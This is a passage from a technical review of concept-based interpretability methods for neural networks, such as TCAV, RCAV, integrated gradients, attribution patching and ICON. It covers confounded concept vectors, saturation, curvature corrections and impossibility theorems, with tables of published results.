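Here I is an image, E is an average over images, and "do" means setting the concept to a value while leaving everything else about the image unchanged. Without "do", the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, and these can differ in many other ways.

Goyal and colleagues' simplest images each show one coloured bar. The network has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept is the bar's colour, red or green. In one dataset, 90 percent of the horizontal bars and 10 percent of the vertical ones were red. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they changed only a bar's colour. The causal concept effect was therefore zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

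They repeated the comparison with other proportions, and with photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object. In the table, the two percentages are the shares of horizontal and vertical bars that are red, or of bathrooms and showers that contain the object.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | Causal concept effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 90% and 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
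| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Apart from the first row, TCAV puts the networks in nearly the right order. But these networks relied more on the concept when it was more strongly correlated with the class, so a method that measured only the correlation would produce much the same order. TCAV fails on the first row, where reliance did not follow the correlation.

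Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation "probably" misleads TCAV, without testing how. One possible explanation is that the CAV's direction mixes colour with orientation. If the researcher takes the CAV's examples from the 90/10 dataset, 90 percent of the red bars are horizontal but only 10 percent of the green ones are, so the mean difference between red and green contains four-fifths of the shift from vertical to horizontal. The network responds strongly to that shift, so the derivative along "red" is positive even if colour has no effect. With the 60/40 dataset the share is only one-fifth, but the derivative is still positive, and TCAV counts only its sign.

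The direction may also be right, with red raising the score by a tiny amount on every image. The causal effect would then round to zero even though the TCAV score was 1.0. TCAV showed no effect of colour in a balanced dataset, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right, because changing the dataset also changed the network. A better test would keep the network trained on 90/10 data and compute a new CAV from balanced bars. If the derivative vanished, that would show the original direction was wrong.

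The causal concept effect also has limits as a standard. Because it is an average, it can be zero when opposite effects on different images cancel. It also requires images that differ only in the concept, which are hard to produce outside artificial datasets. Goyal and colleagues generated such pairs with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce new images from a description. Their estimates for the last four bar datasets in the table were 0.02, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.59, close to the true values. But they warn that the generator is vulnerable to confounding too. When generating a bicycle, it may add a car if the two often appeared together in training.

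### Edited restaurant reviews

For text, people can do the editing. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to change what a review conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise while leaving the rest alone. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. When two texts differ in one aspect, the change in a model's output from one to the other measures that aspect's effect. They then tested how well several explanation methods could predict these changes.

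The table gives errors for BERT, a language model trained to predict star ratings from one to five. Each effect is a list of five changes, one for each rating. An error of 1.00 in direction means the predicted and measured lists are unrelated on average. The simple baseline predicts the effect of an edit from another review that already has the desired combination of aspects.

| Method | Error in direction | Error in size | Error in both combined |
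|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Simple baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

TCAV estimated the direction of the effects no better than random guessing, and it estimated their size worse than random guessing. Its error in direction was also between 1.00 and 1.02 for the other three models. On an easier task with only positive and negative reviews, its error in size for BERT was 0.30, lower than random guessing (0.52) but higher than the baseline (0.19).

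Much of this poor result is explained by how Abraham and colleagues adapted TCAV. They passed the directional derivatives through a function that squeezes them between −1 and 1, instead of counting their signs. The more serious problem is that their food CAV separates reviews that mention the food, favourably or unfavourably, from reviews that don't, so it stands for "mentions the food" rather than "good food". Removing a complaint about the food raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.00 star on average, and removing praise lowered it by 0.82, so a direction that lumps complaints and praise together is unlikely to predict either effect.

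The method also makes the same prediction for a review regardless of the edit. Turning a complaint about the food into praise is a different change from deleting it, but the derivative along the food CAV is the same for both. The simple baseline uses the intended result of the edit. CEBaB therefore shows that a gradient along a loosely chosen direction can be almost useless for predicting the effect of a real edit. It doesn't show how well TCAV would do with a CAV trained to separate praise from complaints.

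### Auditing a network for an artifact it never saw

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that a method should consider all the concepts together. They describe CAVs as a way to test whether one can decode a concept from a layer. But their comparison is also relevant to gradients, because according to their methods section, both of its CAV scores are gradient-based TCAV scores, rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 and both 0 and 1 become 1. One score uses the weights of a linear classifier and the other uses the mean difference.

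ICON works without gradients, using the activations at one layer, a list of labelled concepts and the network's predicted outcome. It first uses partial least squares to find a combination of concepts and a combination of activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It removes these from the data and looks for the next pair, until further pairs add little. For each pair, it then splits the explained variance among the concepts. It credits the concept with the largest weight in the combination first, including any variance that concept shares with the others, and credits each later concept only with what it adds. The result is a percentage of the layer's variance for each concept and a remainder that none of them explains.

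Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on images simulated with a known causal model of 100 concepts. Only 15 of the concepts affected the images, while many of the others were merely correlated with one of the 15. They calculated each concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that comes from setting the concept to different values. On a scale from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for none, ICON's average errors were 0.34 and 0.22 in two hidden layers. The best of the seven other methods, which included both CAV scores, had errors of 0.52 and 0.39.

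This comparison favours ICON because its scores, like the true values, are shares of variance. TCAV scores are not, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that part of the CAVs' error reflects this difference in scale. At the logit, a share of the layer's variance is also a share of the output's variance, which is closer to what reliance means. CAV scores are undefined there, and an ordinary regression method had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 compared with 0.15).

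The second test used real photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues removed every photograph that showed the dark circular frame of a microscope lens and trained VGG16 on the rest. They then audited the network on images, adding the frame to between 10 and 90 percent of the melanomas. This raised the correlation between the frame and melanoma in the audit images from 0.30 to 0.94 without changing the network. In the network's last two layers, ICON gave the frame less than 1 percent of the total importance at every correlation level. The score from a linear probe rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 percent, and both CAV scores were high throughout.

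The same pattern appeared with a second network that had learned to use the frame but had never seen the timestamp. ICON's score for the timestamp was below 1 percent. The mean-difference CAV gave it about 9 percent, and the classifier-based CAV gave it between 0.5 and 11 percent, depending on the correlation. An equal split among the audit's nine artifacts and nine diagnoses would give each 5.6 percent.

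In both tests, Rane and colleagues treat the artifact's true importance in the last two layers as zero and count any appreciable score as a false positive, because a network can't have learned to use an artifact that never appeared in its training data. But such a network may still respond to the artifact, since a dark frame changes an image's brightness and edges, which can change the logits. They had the same photographs with and without the frame, so comparing the clean network's logits on each pair would have shown whether the frame affected them.

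The choice of layers is another problem for the comparison. When only the final weighted sums follow a layer, the rescaling gives every CAV the maximum importance of 1, even one that points in a random direction. The high CAV scores in the last two layers may therefore come partly from the scoring formula rather than confounding.

Explained variance describes what a layer contains, much of which may not affect the output, so ICON's low scores don't measure causal effects either. Suppose that nine of a layer's ten numbers follow concept c, that the tenth follows an independent concept d, and that the logit depends only on the tenth. After ICON standardises each number, c explains 90 percent of the layer's variance and d explains 10 percent, but changing c would not change the logit. ICON also gives shared variance to the strongest concept, which prevents many false alarms, but if the network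 uses two closely correlated concepts, the weaker one may get almost no credit.

Rane and colleagues call ICON observational and recommend checking its findings with other tests. They did this for a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans, whose output ICON attributed mainly to sex. When they trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell from 60.0 to 53.3 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This suggests that most of the usable signal came from sex, although the result concerns what a network can learn from the data and doesn't directly test the original network.

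### Choosing better examples

A researcher can remove a confounder by choosing examples that match on it, but only if they know about the confounder. For the coloured bars, matching would mean comparing red horizontal bars with green horizontal ones. The relative CAVs of Kim and colleagues work in a similar way. If striped, dotted and meshed textures are all close-up photographs, a CAV that separates stripes from the other two no longer includes whatever distinguishes close-ups from ordinary scenes. But the derivative along it describes a change from dots and meshes to stripes, rather than the addition of stripes to a plain surface.

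A CAV may also fail to stand for its concept because the comparison images were poorly chosen. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained CAVs for features that doctors look for in skin lesions. With random images as the comparison, the classifiers were right only 50 to 65 percent of the time. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent, but the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were now often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this was because each pair of opposites shared the same comparison images. Both vessel CAVs may have come to stand for "has visible vessels". They concluded that neither set of comparison images could produce meaningful TCAV scores for these features.

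They found the problem by computing the cosine similarity between CAVs, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. This takes little computation and checks for entanglement, where a CAV for one concept also responds to another. To test the check, they generated images of coloured and textured shapes and trained one network on data in which colour, shape and texture were independent. Its CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In a second network's training data, only triangles were red, and the similarity was slightly positive. In a third network's data, red and triangles always appeared together, and the two CAVs were almost identical.

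For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles should matter. In the second network, "red" also had a high TCAV score, which Nicolson and colleagues call misleading. They infer that the network probably didn't use colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images. This shows that the network can recognise triangles that aren't red, but red could still raise the logit, since every red shape in the training data was a triangle and so colour was useful evidence. Recolouring a triangle without changing its shape would show whether it does.

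The remedy also depends on where the entanglement comes from. If red and triangles occur together only in the photographs used for the CAV, better photographs will correct the direction. If the network uses overlapping activations for red and triangles, making a shape red also moves the activation towards "triangle". The derivative along that shift then measures a real response to colour, and removing the overlap from the CAV would hide it.

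A low similarity is only limited reassurance, because researchers can compare a CAV only with concepts for which they have examples, and no comparison will reveal a confounder nobody has thought of. Some similarities also reflect how concepts exclude one another. In the networks that Nicolson and colleagues studied, the CAV for "red" often pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so a positive derivative along it could mean that the logit falls in response to blue.

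### Checking several layers and positions

Nicolson and colleagues also recommend computing CAVs at several layers. They proved that vectors at two layers can have the same effect for every input only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats at intervals of the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, so CAVs with the same label at different layers generally test different things. In their experiments, TCAV scores at most layers usually fell on the same side of the score for random CAVs. But for 14 percent of concept-class combinations in ResNet-50, and 23 percent in the networks trained on shapes, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different result from the rest. Agreement across layers makes an accidental result less likely, but it doesn't rule out confounding, because the same unbalanced photographs can tilt the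 CAV at every layer.

Position can distort a CAV in the same way that another concept can. A convolutional network's activation has a separate list of numbers for each region of the image. If the stripes in the examples are always on the left, the CAV will have large entries for the left of the image and small ones for the right, and it will stand for "stripes on the left". To reveal this, Nicolson and colleagues map the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each region. For a class they defined as striped triangles on the left, CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while scores for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs.

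In the skin images, the map for "dark borders" was strong only at the top, although borders can appear on any side. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAVs for this and two other artifacts more accurate but hardly changed the map. Even with flipping, the CAV for "ruler" appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at a later one, although its accuracy at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers, which seems right.

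The most direct way to avoid confounding is to take pairs of images that differ only in the concept and use the difference between their activations as the direction. This works to the extent that the edits change nothing else. But a researcher who has such pairs can also run both images through the network and measure how much the output changes, so the gradient saves little work unless they want to apply the same direction to images that are harder to edit. Other researchers learn a direction by optimising the effect of an intervention. This does not require such pairs, but the direction may produce the effect for the wrong reason.

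### Manipulating a CAV on purpose

The freedom to choose comparison images also makes it possible to produce a desired explanation. A company wanting to show that its model ignores a patient's sex, for example, could try many sets of images and publish only the one with a reassuring score. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues examined a worst case. They chose a sign for each of three classes in ResNet-18 and adjusted the concept vector until the derivatives for many images had the chosen signs. Choosing different signs produced very different distributions of derivatives for the same network and images.

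This attack changes the vector directly, so it shows how far TCAV scores can move when someone controls the direction, but not that a believable set of photographs could produce the same vector. An auditor can reduce the risk by finalizing the examples before seeing any scores and by repeating the test with comparison images from an independent source.

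## When does the slope at one point mispredict the effect of a larger change?

The derivative along a direction may not predict the effect of removing a concept, even when the direction represents exactly that concept. Removal can move the activation a long way, and if the slope changes along the way, multiplying the initial slope by the distance gives the wrong effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

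### Saturation and sign reversal

Write M for the output, a for the current activation and δ for the change an intervention makes. If the function is smooth, Taylor's theorem splits the finite effect into three parts:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the first-order estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at a, and δᵀHδ describes how the slope starts to change as the activation moves along δ. The remainder comes from any later change in the curvature. Halving δ halves the first term, quarters the curvature term and, when δ is small, cuts the remainder to an eighth or less. The first-order estimate works for small changes because the other terms shrink faster than it does.

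Suppose that the output depends on a single number c, the strength of the concept, and that

y = min(c, 1)

The output rises with c until c reaches 1 and then stays flat. A classifier that needs some stripes but gains nothing from more would behave like this. At c = 2 the slope is 0, so the first-order estimate of removing the concept is 0, but setting c to zero lowers y by 1. The curvature at c = 2 is also zero, which leaves the whole effect in the remainder. (Taylor's theorem doesn't strictly apply across the kink at c = 1, but rounding off the corner would hardly change these numbers.)

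The slope can also have the wrong sign. Take

y = 3c − c²

This function peaks at c = 1.5. At c = 2, the slope is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. Removing the concept changes c from 2 to 0, so the first-order estimate is (−1) × (−2) = +2, but y actually falls from 2 to 0, an effect of −2. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the curvature term is ½ × (−2) × (−2)² = −4. Adding it to the first-order estimate gives the true effect, because a quadratic function has no remainder after the second-order term.

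TCAV would not count either input as positive, although removing the concept lowers the output in both cases. The derivatives are correct, because adding slightly more of the concept would leave the first output unchanged and lower the second.

### Taking a finite step along the CAV

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replace the derivative with the result of an actual step. Their method, RCAV, moves the activation a distance α along a CAV v of length one and runs the remaining layers:

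s = p(a + αv) − p(a)

Here p is the probability the network gives the class, and α is 10 in most of the paper's tests. The score for a whole class still depends only on the sign of s for each image. It is the share of images for which s is not negative, minus 0.5.

RCAV always steps towards more of the concept, so it misses saturation. If the output is min(c, 1) and c = 2, adding any amount to c leaves the output at 1. Subtracting 0.5 changes nothing either, and only a step of −2 shows the full effect of removing the concept. If the output is 3c − c², again starting at c = 2, a step of −0.5 raises it by 0.25, a step of −1 leaves it unchanged, and a step of −2 lowers it by 2. Measuring a finite step gives the exact effect of that step, but not of any other. To test reliance on a concept that is already present, the step has to remove all of it.

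Pfau and colleagues tested RCAV on slides of lymph node tissue. They raised the contrast of the cancerous images and trained Inception V3 on the result, so the network could use contrast as a sign of cancer. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 percent and recorded how much the prediction changed. Given two images, RCAV correctly predicted which one's prediction would change more 92 percent of the time. TCAV's derivative was correct 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On pictures of clothes with altered textures, RCAV was correct 64 percent of the time and TCAV 53 percent.

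They conclude that the first-order approximation fails even for such small changes, but their own test of step sizes suggests another explanation. With a step of 0.1 instead of 10, RCAV still ordered 81 percent of pairs correctly, and the average change in probability shrank in proportion, from 0.002 to 0.00002, so on average the response was close to linear over this range. Besides taking a finite step, RCAV measures the class's probability, while TCAV as Kim and colleagues define it uses the logit. This difference may account for much of the improvement, because the true effects in this test were changes in probability. With two classes, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the logits, so an image that the network classifies with near certainty gets a small score even if its logits respond strongly. The result of 45 percent also comes from the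 earliest of four layers. At the other three, TCAV ordered 68 to 70 percent of pairs correctly, and RCAV 83 to 91 percent.

RCAV also replaces TCAV's t-test with a permutation test. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the labels of the concept examples, train a CAV on the shuffled set, and repeat this up to 500 times. A concept is significant only if few of these meaningless CAVs score as far from neutral as the real one. Unlike the t-test, this accounts for chance differences between small sets of examples. As a control, Pfau and colleagues tested textures on the class "great white shark", where textures seemed irrelevant. With the t-test, TCAV found a significant effect in every case and RCAV in 93 percent. With the permutation test, the rates fell to 60 percent for TCAV and 13 percent for RCAV. The true effect of texture on this class is unknown, but a test that finds every concept significant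 can't distinguish relevant concepts from irrelevant ones.

### Averaging the slope along a path

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the same saturated function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to argue against relying on gradients. They propose that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature should receive some credit. With an input of x = 2 and a baseline of x = 0, the output changes from 0 to 1, but x receives no credit because the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

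Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For min(c, 1), with a baseline of c = 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1. For 3c − c², the slope falls steadily from 3 to −1, so the average is 1 and the result is 2. Removal follows the path in reverse, so its effects are −1 and −2. For a single feature, the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that these results are correct. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 evaluations.

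The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the saturated case were c = 1, the attribution would be 0, since lowering c from 2 to 1 doesn't change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image classifiers and a vector of zeros for text, but neither necessarily represents the absence of a particular concept. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat this dependence on the baseline as a consequence of how the attribution question is formulated, and recommend that studies report the assumptions behind their attributions.

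When there are several features, integrated gradients changes them all together along the path. Their attributions add up to the total change in the output, but because features interact, one feature's attribution may differ from the effect of removing it alone. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) has this limitation because it applies integrated gradients to concepts. It moves a layer's whole activation from a baseline to its actual value, computes an attribution for each channel, and weights the channels by the CAV. This reduces the saturation problem, but the score does not measure the effect of removing the concept, since everything else at that layer changes along the same path.

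To measure the effect of the concept alone, a researcher would move the activation only along the concept direction and average the gradients along that path. But a single run with the concept removed gives the same effect exactly, while the average only approximates it and requires many gradient computations. Averaging saves computation only when one path covers many features at once, and the result then includes interactions between those features.

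### Adding the curvature term

*When Attribution Patching Lies* adds the curvature term to the first-order estimate, using only derivatives at the starting point. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the Hessian has almost 17 million entries, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Software computes this by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. The dot product of Hδ with δ then gives δᵀHδ. In the paper's timings, the corrected estimate takes almost three times as long as attribution patching.

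The same quantity gives a reliability score, the size of the curvature term relative to the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M(a) · δ|)

If R is close to 0, the curvature at the starting point barely changes the estimate. If R is 1, the curvature term either cancels the estimate or doubles it. For 3c − c² at c = 2, R is 8/(2 × 2) = 2, so the estimate's sign may be wrong. In this case it is wrong, and adding the curvature term corrects it.

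For min(c, 1), the slope and the curvature are both zero, so the corrected estimate is still 0. The paper treats R as infinite whenever the first-order estimate is zero, which would at least flag this input. With even a slight slope, that rule no longer applies. At c = 2, min(c, 1) + 0.1c has a slope of 0.1 and no curvature, so R is 0. The first-order estimate of the effect of removal is −0.2, but the true effect is −1.2.

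This problem occurs generally in ReLU networks such as VGG16. The function from a layer to a logit is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and the correction does nothing. The paper's theory assumes a smooth function, which fits the language models it tests, but smooth functions can also saturate, as 1 − exp(−3c) does. At c = 2, removing the concept lowers this function by 0.998, but the first-order estimate of the drop is 0.015 and the corrected estimate is 0.059. R is 3, so the score detects the problem, but the correction recovers little of the effect.

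For large changes, the paper divides δ into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and curvature term at the start of each. If the function is smooth enough, the error bound falls as 1/K². For min(c, 1), moving from c = 2 to c = 0 in five steps gives slopes of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and an estimate of −0.8. With 25 steps, the estimate is −0.96. The improvement here comes entirely from evaluating the slope along the path, because the curvature is zero at every step.

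| Estimated effect of removal at c = 2 | min(c, 1) | 3c − c² |
|---|---|---|
| Slope only | 0 | +2 |
| Slope and curvature at c = 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Slope and curvature, five steps | −0.8 | −2 |
| Average slope along the path | −1 | −2 |
| True effect | −1 | −2 |

### Results in language models

*When Attribution Patching Lies* tests the correction on five model families, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B (9 billion). In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the patch comes from a prompt with the names swapped. In another, the model completes factual statements, and the patch comes from a prompt with one word replaced at random. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

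| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The correction removes most of the error in two of these cases. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error, because the patch is so large that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicts the rest of the path. On factual statements, most of the error remains regardless of the method.

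The paper also reports that the correction reduces the median error across all attention heads by 72 to 90 percent, depending on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the median falls from 7.4 to 0.8 percent on factual prompts. The correction reduces error only slightly for the five most important heads in that model, so it helps the typical head far more than the heads a researcher most wants to identify.

With integrated gradients, the path average should equal the true patching effect given enough steps, because the paper moves one head at a time. On Pythia-410M, however, an error of 17.3 percent remained with 10 steps and 18.5 percent with 35. The path may be too irregular for 35 steps to capture, or the gradients and the patching experiment may not describe exactly the same change. If they do not, no correction for curvature could remove the error.

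The reliability score is a useful but imprecise warning of large errors. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the components with errors above 50 percent, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large. One success was a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names. Its true effect was 0.77, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

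The paper recommends computing the score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. On GPT-2, this captured 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation. But the score contains δᵀHδ, and the single-step correction is half of that term, so computing the score already provides the correction. Skipping components therefore saves computation only if the researcher computes the scores more efficiently or goes on to use several steps.

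### Where the curvature comes from

According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a neuron's own nonlinearity can't be used to correct slope-based estimates. A neuron in a language model applies a nonlinear function f to its input z, and f″(z) is easy to compute. But in three models, the second derivative of the output with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with f″(z) produced errors above 750 percent. The paper concludes that the main source of error is the response of the later layers.

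The comparison is not quite fair to the neuron. If g is the function that the later layers compute from the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = g″ · f′(z)² + g′ · f″(z)

The neuron's own curvature is multiplied by g′, the slope of the later layers. Because g′ differs between neurons, leaving it out would produce a weak correlation even if the second term dominated.

The paper's other results suggest that the second term matters for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35 percent for estimates based on neurons' inputs and 4 percent for those based on their outputs. Patching a neuron's input has the same true effect as patching its output with the corresponding value. The output-based estimate avoids only the neuron's own nonlinearity, which therefore seems to cause most of the 35 percent error. Taking the gradient after the nonlinear function removes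 much of this error without extra computation. The same fix isn't available for attention heads, because their output goes directly into a weighted sum and all the curvature lies in later layers.

### What the corrections cost

*When Attribution Patching Lies* presents the curvature correction as an alternative to integrated gradients that needs less computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps of integrated gradients for each head require 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. One task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor (GPU). The single-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. In smaller models, five steps with curvature took about as much computation as ten steps of integrated gradients. Their errors were statistically indistinguishable on seven of nine tasks, and the curvature method did slightly better on the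 other two. The paper also reports that on Pythia-410M the curvature method had a lower error than 35 steps of integrated gradients, with less than a third of the computation, but ten steps of integrated gradients had a lower error than either.

Direct patching is a more relevant comparison. Patching all 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, a tenth as many as integrated gradients, and no backward passes. The curvature correction can take less compute than direct patching because the paper computes one Hessian-vector product for all components at once. But each component's correction then includes its cross-terms with the other components, which don't contribute to the effect of patching it alone.

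Zhang and colleagues timed corrections for individual neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Correcting 256 neurons with five steps took about 170 seconds per layer. Patching every neuron in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task, and left no approximation error. In a separate test on attention heads, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 patched runs, partly because the patched prompts ran in batches of 16 while the products ran one at a time.

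Their alternative uses the patched runs to correct the other estimates. They patch 64 neurons spread evenly across the range of first-order estimates, take the median of the 64 errors, and add it to the estimate of every neuron they don't patch. Of the remaining neurons, they then patch the 192 with the largest estimates. This had 17 to 26 percent less error than spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. The correction works because many neurons' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. But the sample has to be representative. When they took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings. And because every unpatched neuron receives the same correction, this method can't find a single saturated neuron with an unusually large effect.

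### What complete and linear attributions cannot guarantee

Integrated gradients gives the correct effect of removing the concept in both of the simple cases, but it doesn't show whether a small increase in c would raise or lower the output. At c = 2, the attribution is 2 for both y = 3c − c² and y = c, even though a slight increase in c lowers the first output and raises the second.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects a large family of methods. They consider methods with two properties:

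- A method is complete if the attributions of all features add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature receives the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages what a feature adds to different combinations of other features.

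Suppose a user applies some rule to a model's attributions, and nothing else, to decide which of two behaviours the model shows when one feature changes by at most δ, such as whether the output rises or falls. Take the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and its lowest over all models with the second. According to the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives a total of exactly 1, so no rule does better than that by this measure.

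The proof constructs models whose relevant behavior depends on only one feature. For a function h of one feature, completeness and linearity fix the attribution as h(x) minus the average of h over the baseline. Changing h only away from x can give this difference any value. A function that rises at x and one that falls there can therefore receive the same attribution.

This argument assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about, because otherwise there would be nowhere to bend the function. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the bent functions, as the class of ReLU networks of reasonable size does. The theorem doesn't cover removing a single feature all the way to the baseline, where completeness gives the exact answer. It also describes the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative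 for a particular trained network.

To address this second limitation, Bilodeau and colleagues first examined the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under a condition on the baseline, any complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether attributions predicted if the output would rise or fall and if the change would be large. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image features were single pixels, which have little effect on their own, so the image result may not carry over to concepts.

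*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging practical results. It ranks positions in a text by attribution and compares these rankings with random orders. The attribution rankings did better for 91 percent of targets in a test that deletes positions and for 78 percent in a test that inserts them. How closely the attributions satisfied the axiom was a poor predictor of whether a ranking was useful.

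The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can always distinguish a sensitive output from an insensitive one if the change is small enough, but it can fail for larger changes when the output saturates. The theorem also doesn't apply to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores from interventions. Only the differences between its scores matter, so adding a constant to all of them changes their sum without changing anything the method computes, which means the method isn't complete. A method can still be inaccurate even if the theorem doesn't apply to it.

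Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changes of interest. To find out whether a feature matters, a user samples n values of it within a range δ and checks whether the output responds. If the output can't change faster than L times the feature, the probability of detecting a response of at least ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the response with probability 0.92. The number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten features. The number also depends on L, which is usually unknown for a deep network. If L were 100, it would take about 575 runs to reach a probability of 0.9 for a single feature.

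A concept direction is a single feature in this sense, however many numbers the activation contains. Running the later layers with c at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 would show the flat stretch of min(c, 1) and the peak of 3c − c². For a few concepts on a few hundred inputs, this takes little enough compute to replace the gradient.

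## How do interactions hide a concept the model depends on?

Varying one concept while holding everything else fixed shows how the output responds to it on one input. The response may differ when a second concept is stronger, weaker or absent. If F(c, d) is the output as a function of the strengths of two concepts, the curvature along c is the second derivative ∂²F/∂c². The interaction is the cross-derivative ∂²F/∂c∂d, the rate at which the slope for c changes as d changes. A Hessian correction for c alone includes the curvature but not the interaction.

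For large changes, the interaction is the effect of c when d is present minus its effect when d is absent:

I = [F(c, d) − F(0, d)] − [F(c, 0) − F(0, 0)]

A positive I means that each concept has a larger effect when the other is present, and a negative I means that one can partly stand in for the other. If F is smooth, I equals c × d times the average cross-derivative over the rectangle between (0, 0) and (c, d). The interaction can therefore be large even if the cross-derivative at the starting point is almost zero. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this formula.

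### Gating

The simplest interaction is a product, y = c·d. The derivative of y with respect to c is d, so it is zero when d is zero and negative when d is negative. Suppose c is the strength of "good" in a restaurant review, and d is 1 in a plain sentence and −1 after "not". Increasing c raises the predicted rating in plain sentences and lowers it in negated ones. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, the mean derivative is zero and the TCAV score is 0.5, although every prediction depends on c.

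The function is linear in c, so the first-order estimate of the effect of removing c, −c·d, is exact for every input. When d = 0, removing c does not change the output, but it would be a mistake to conclude from such inputs that the model ignores c in general. A researcher can avoid this mistake by computing the derivatives separately for inputs with different values of d, or by using a variance share that includes interactions.

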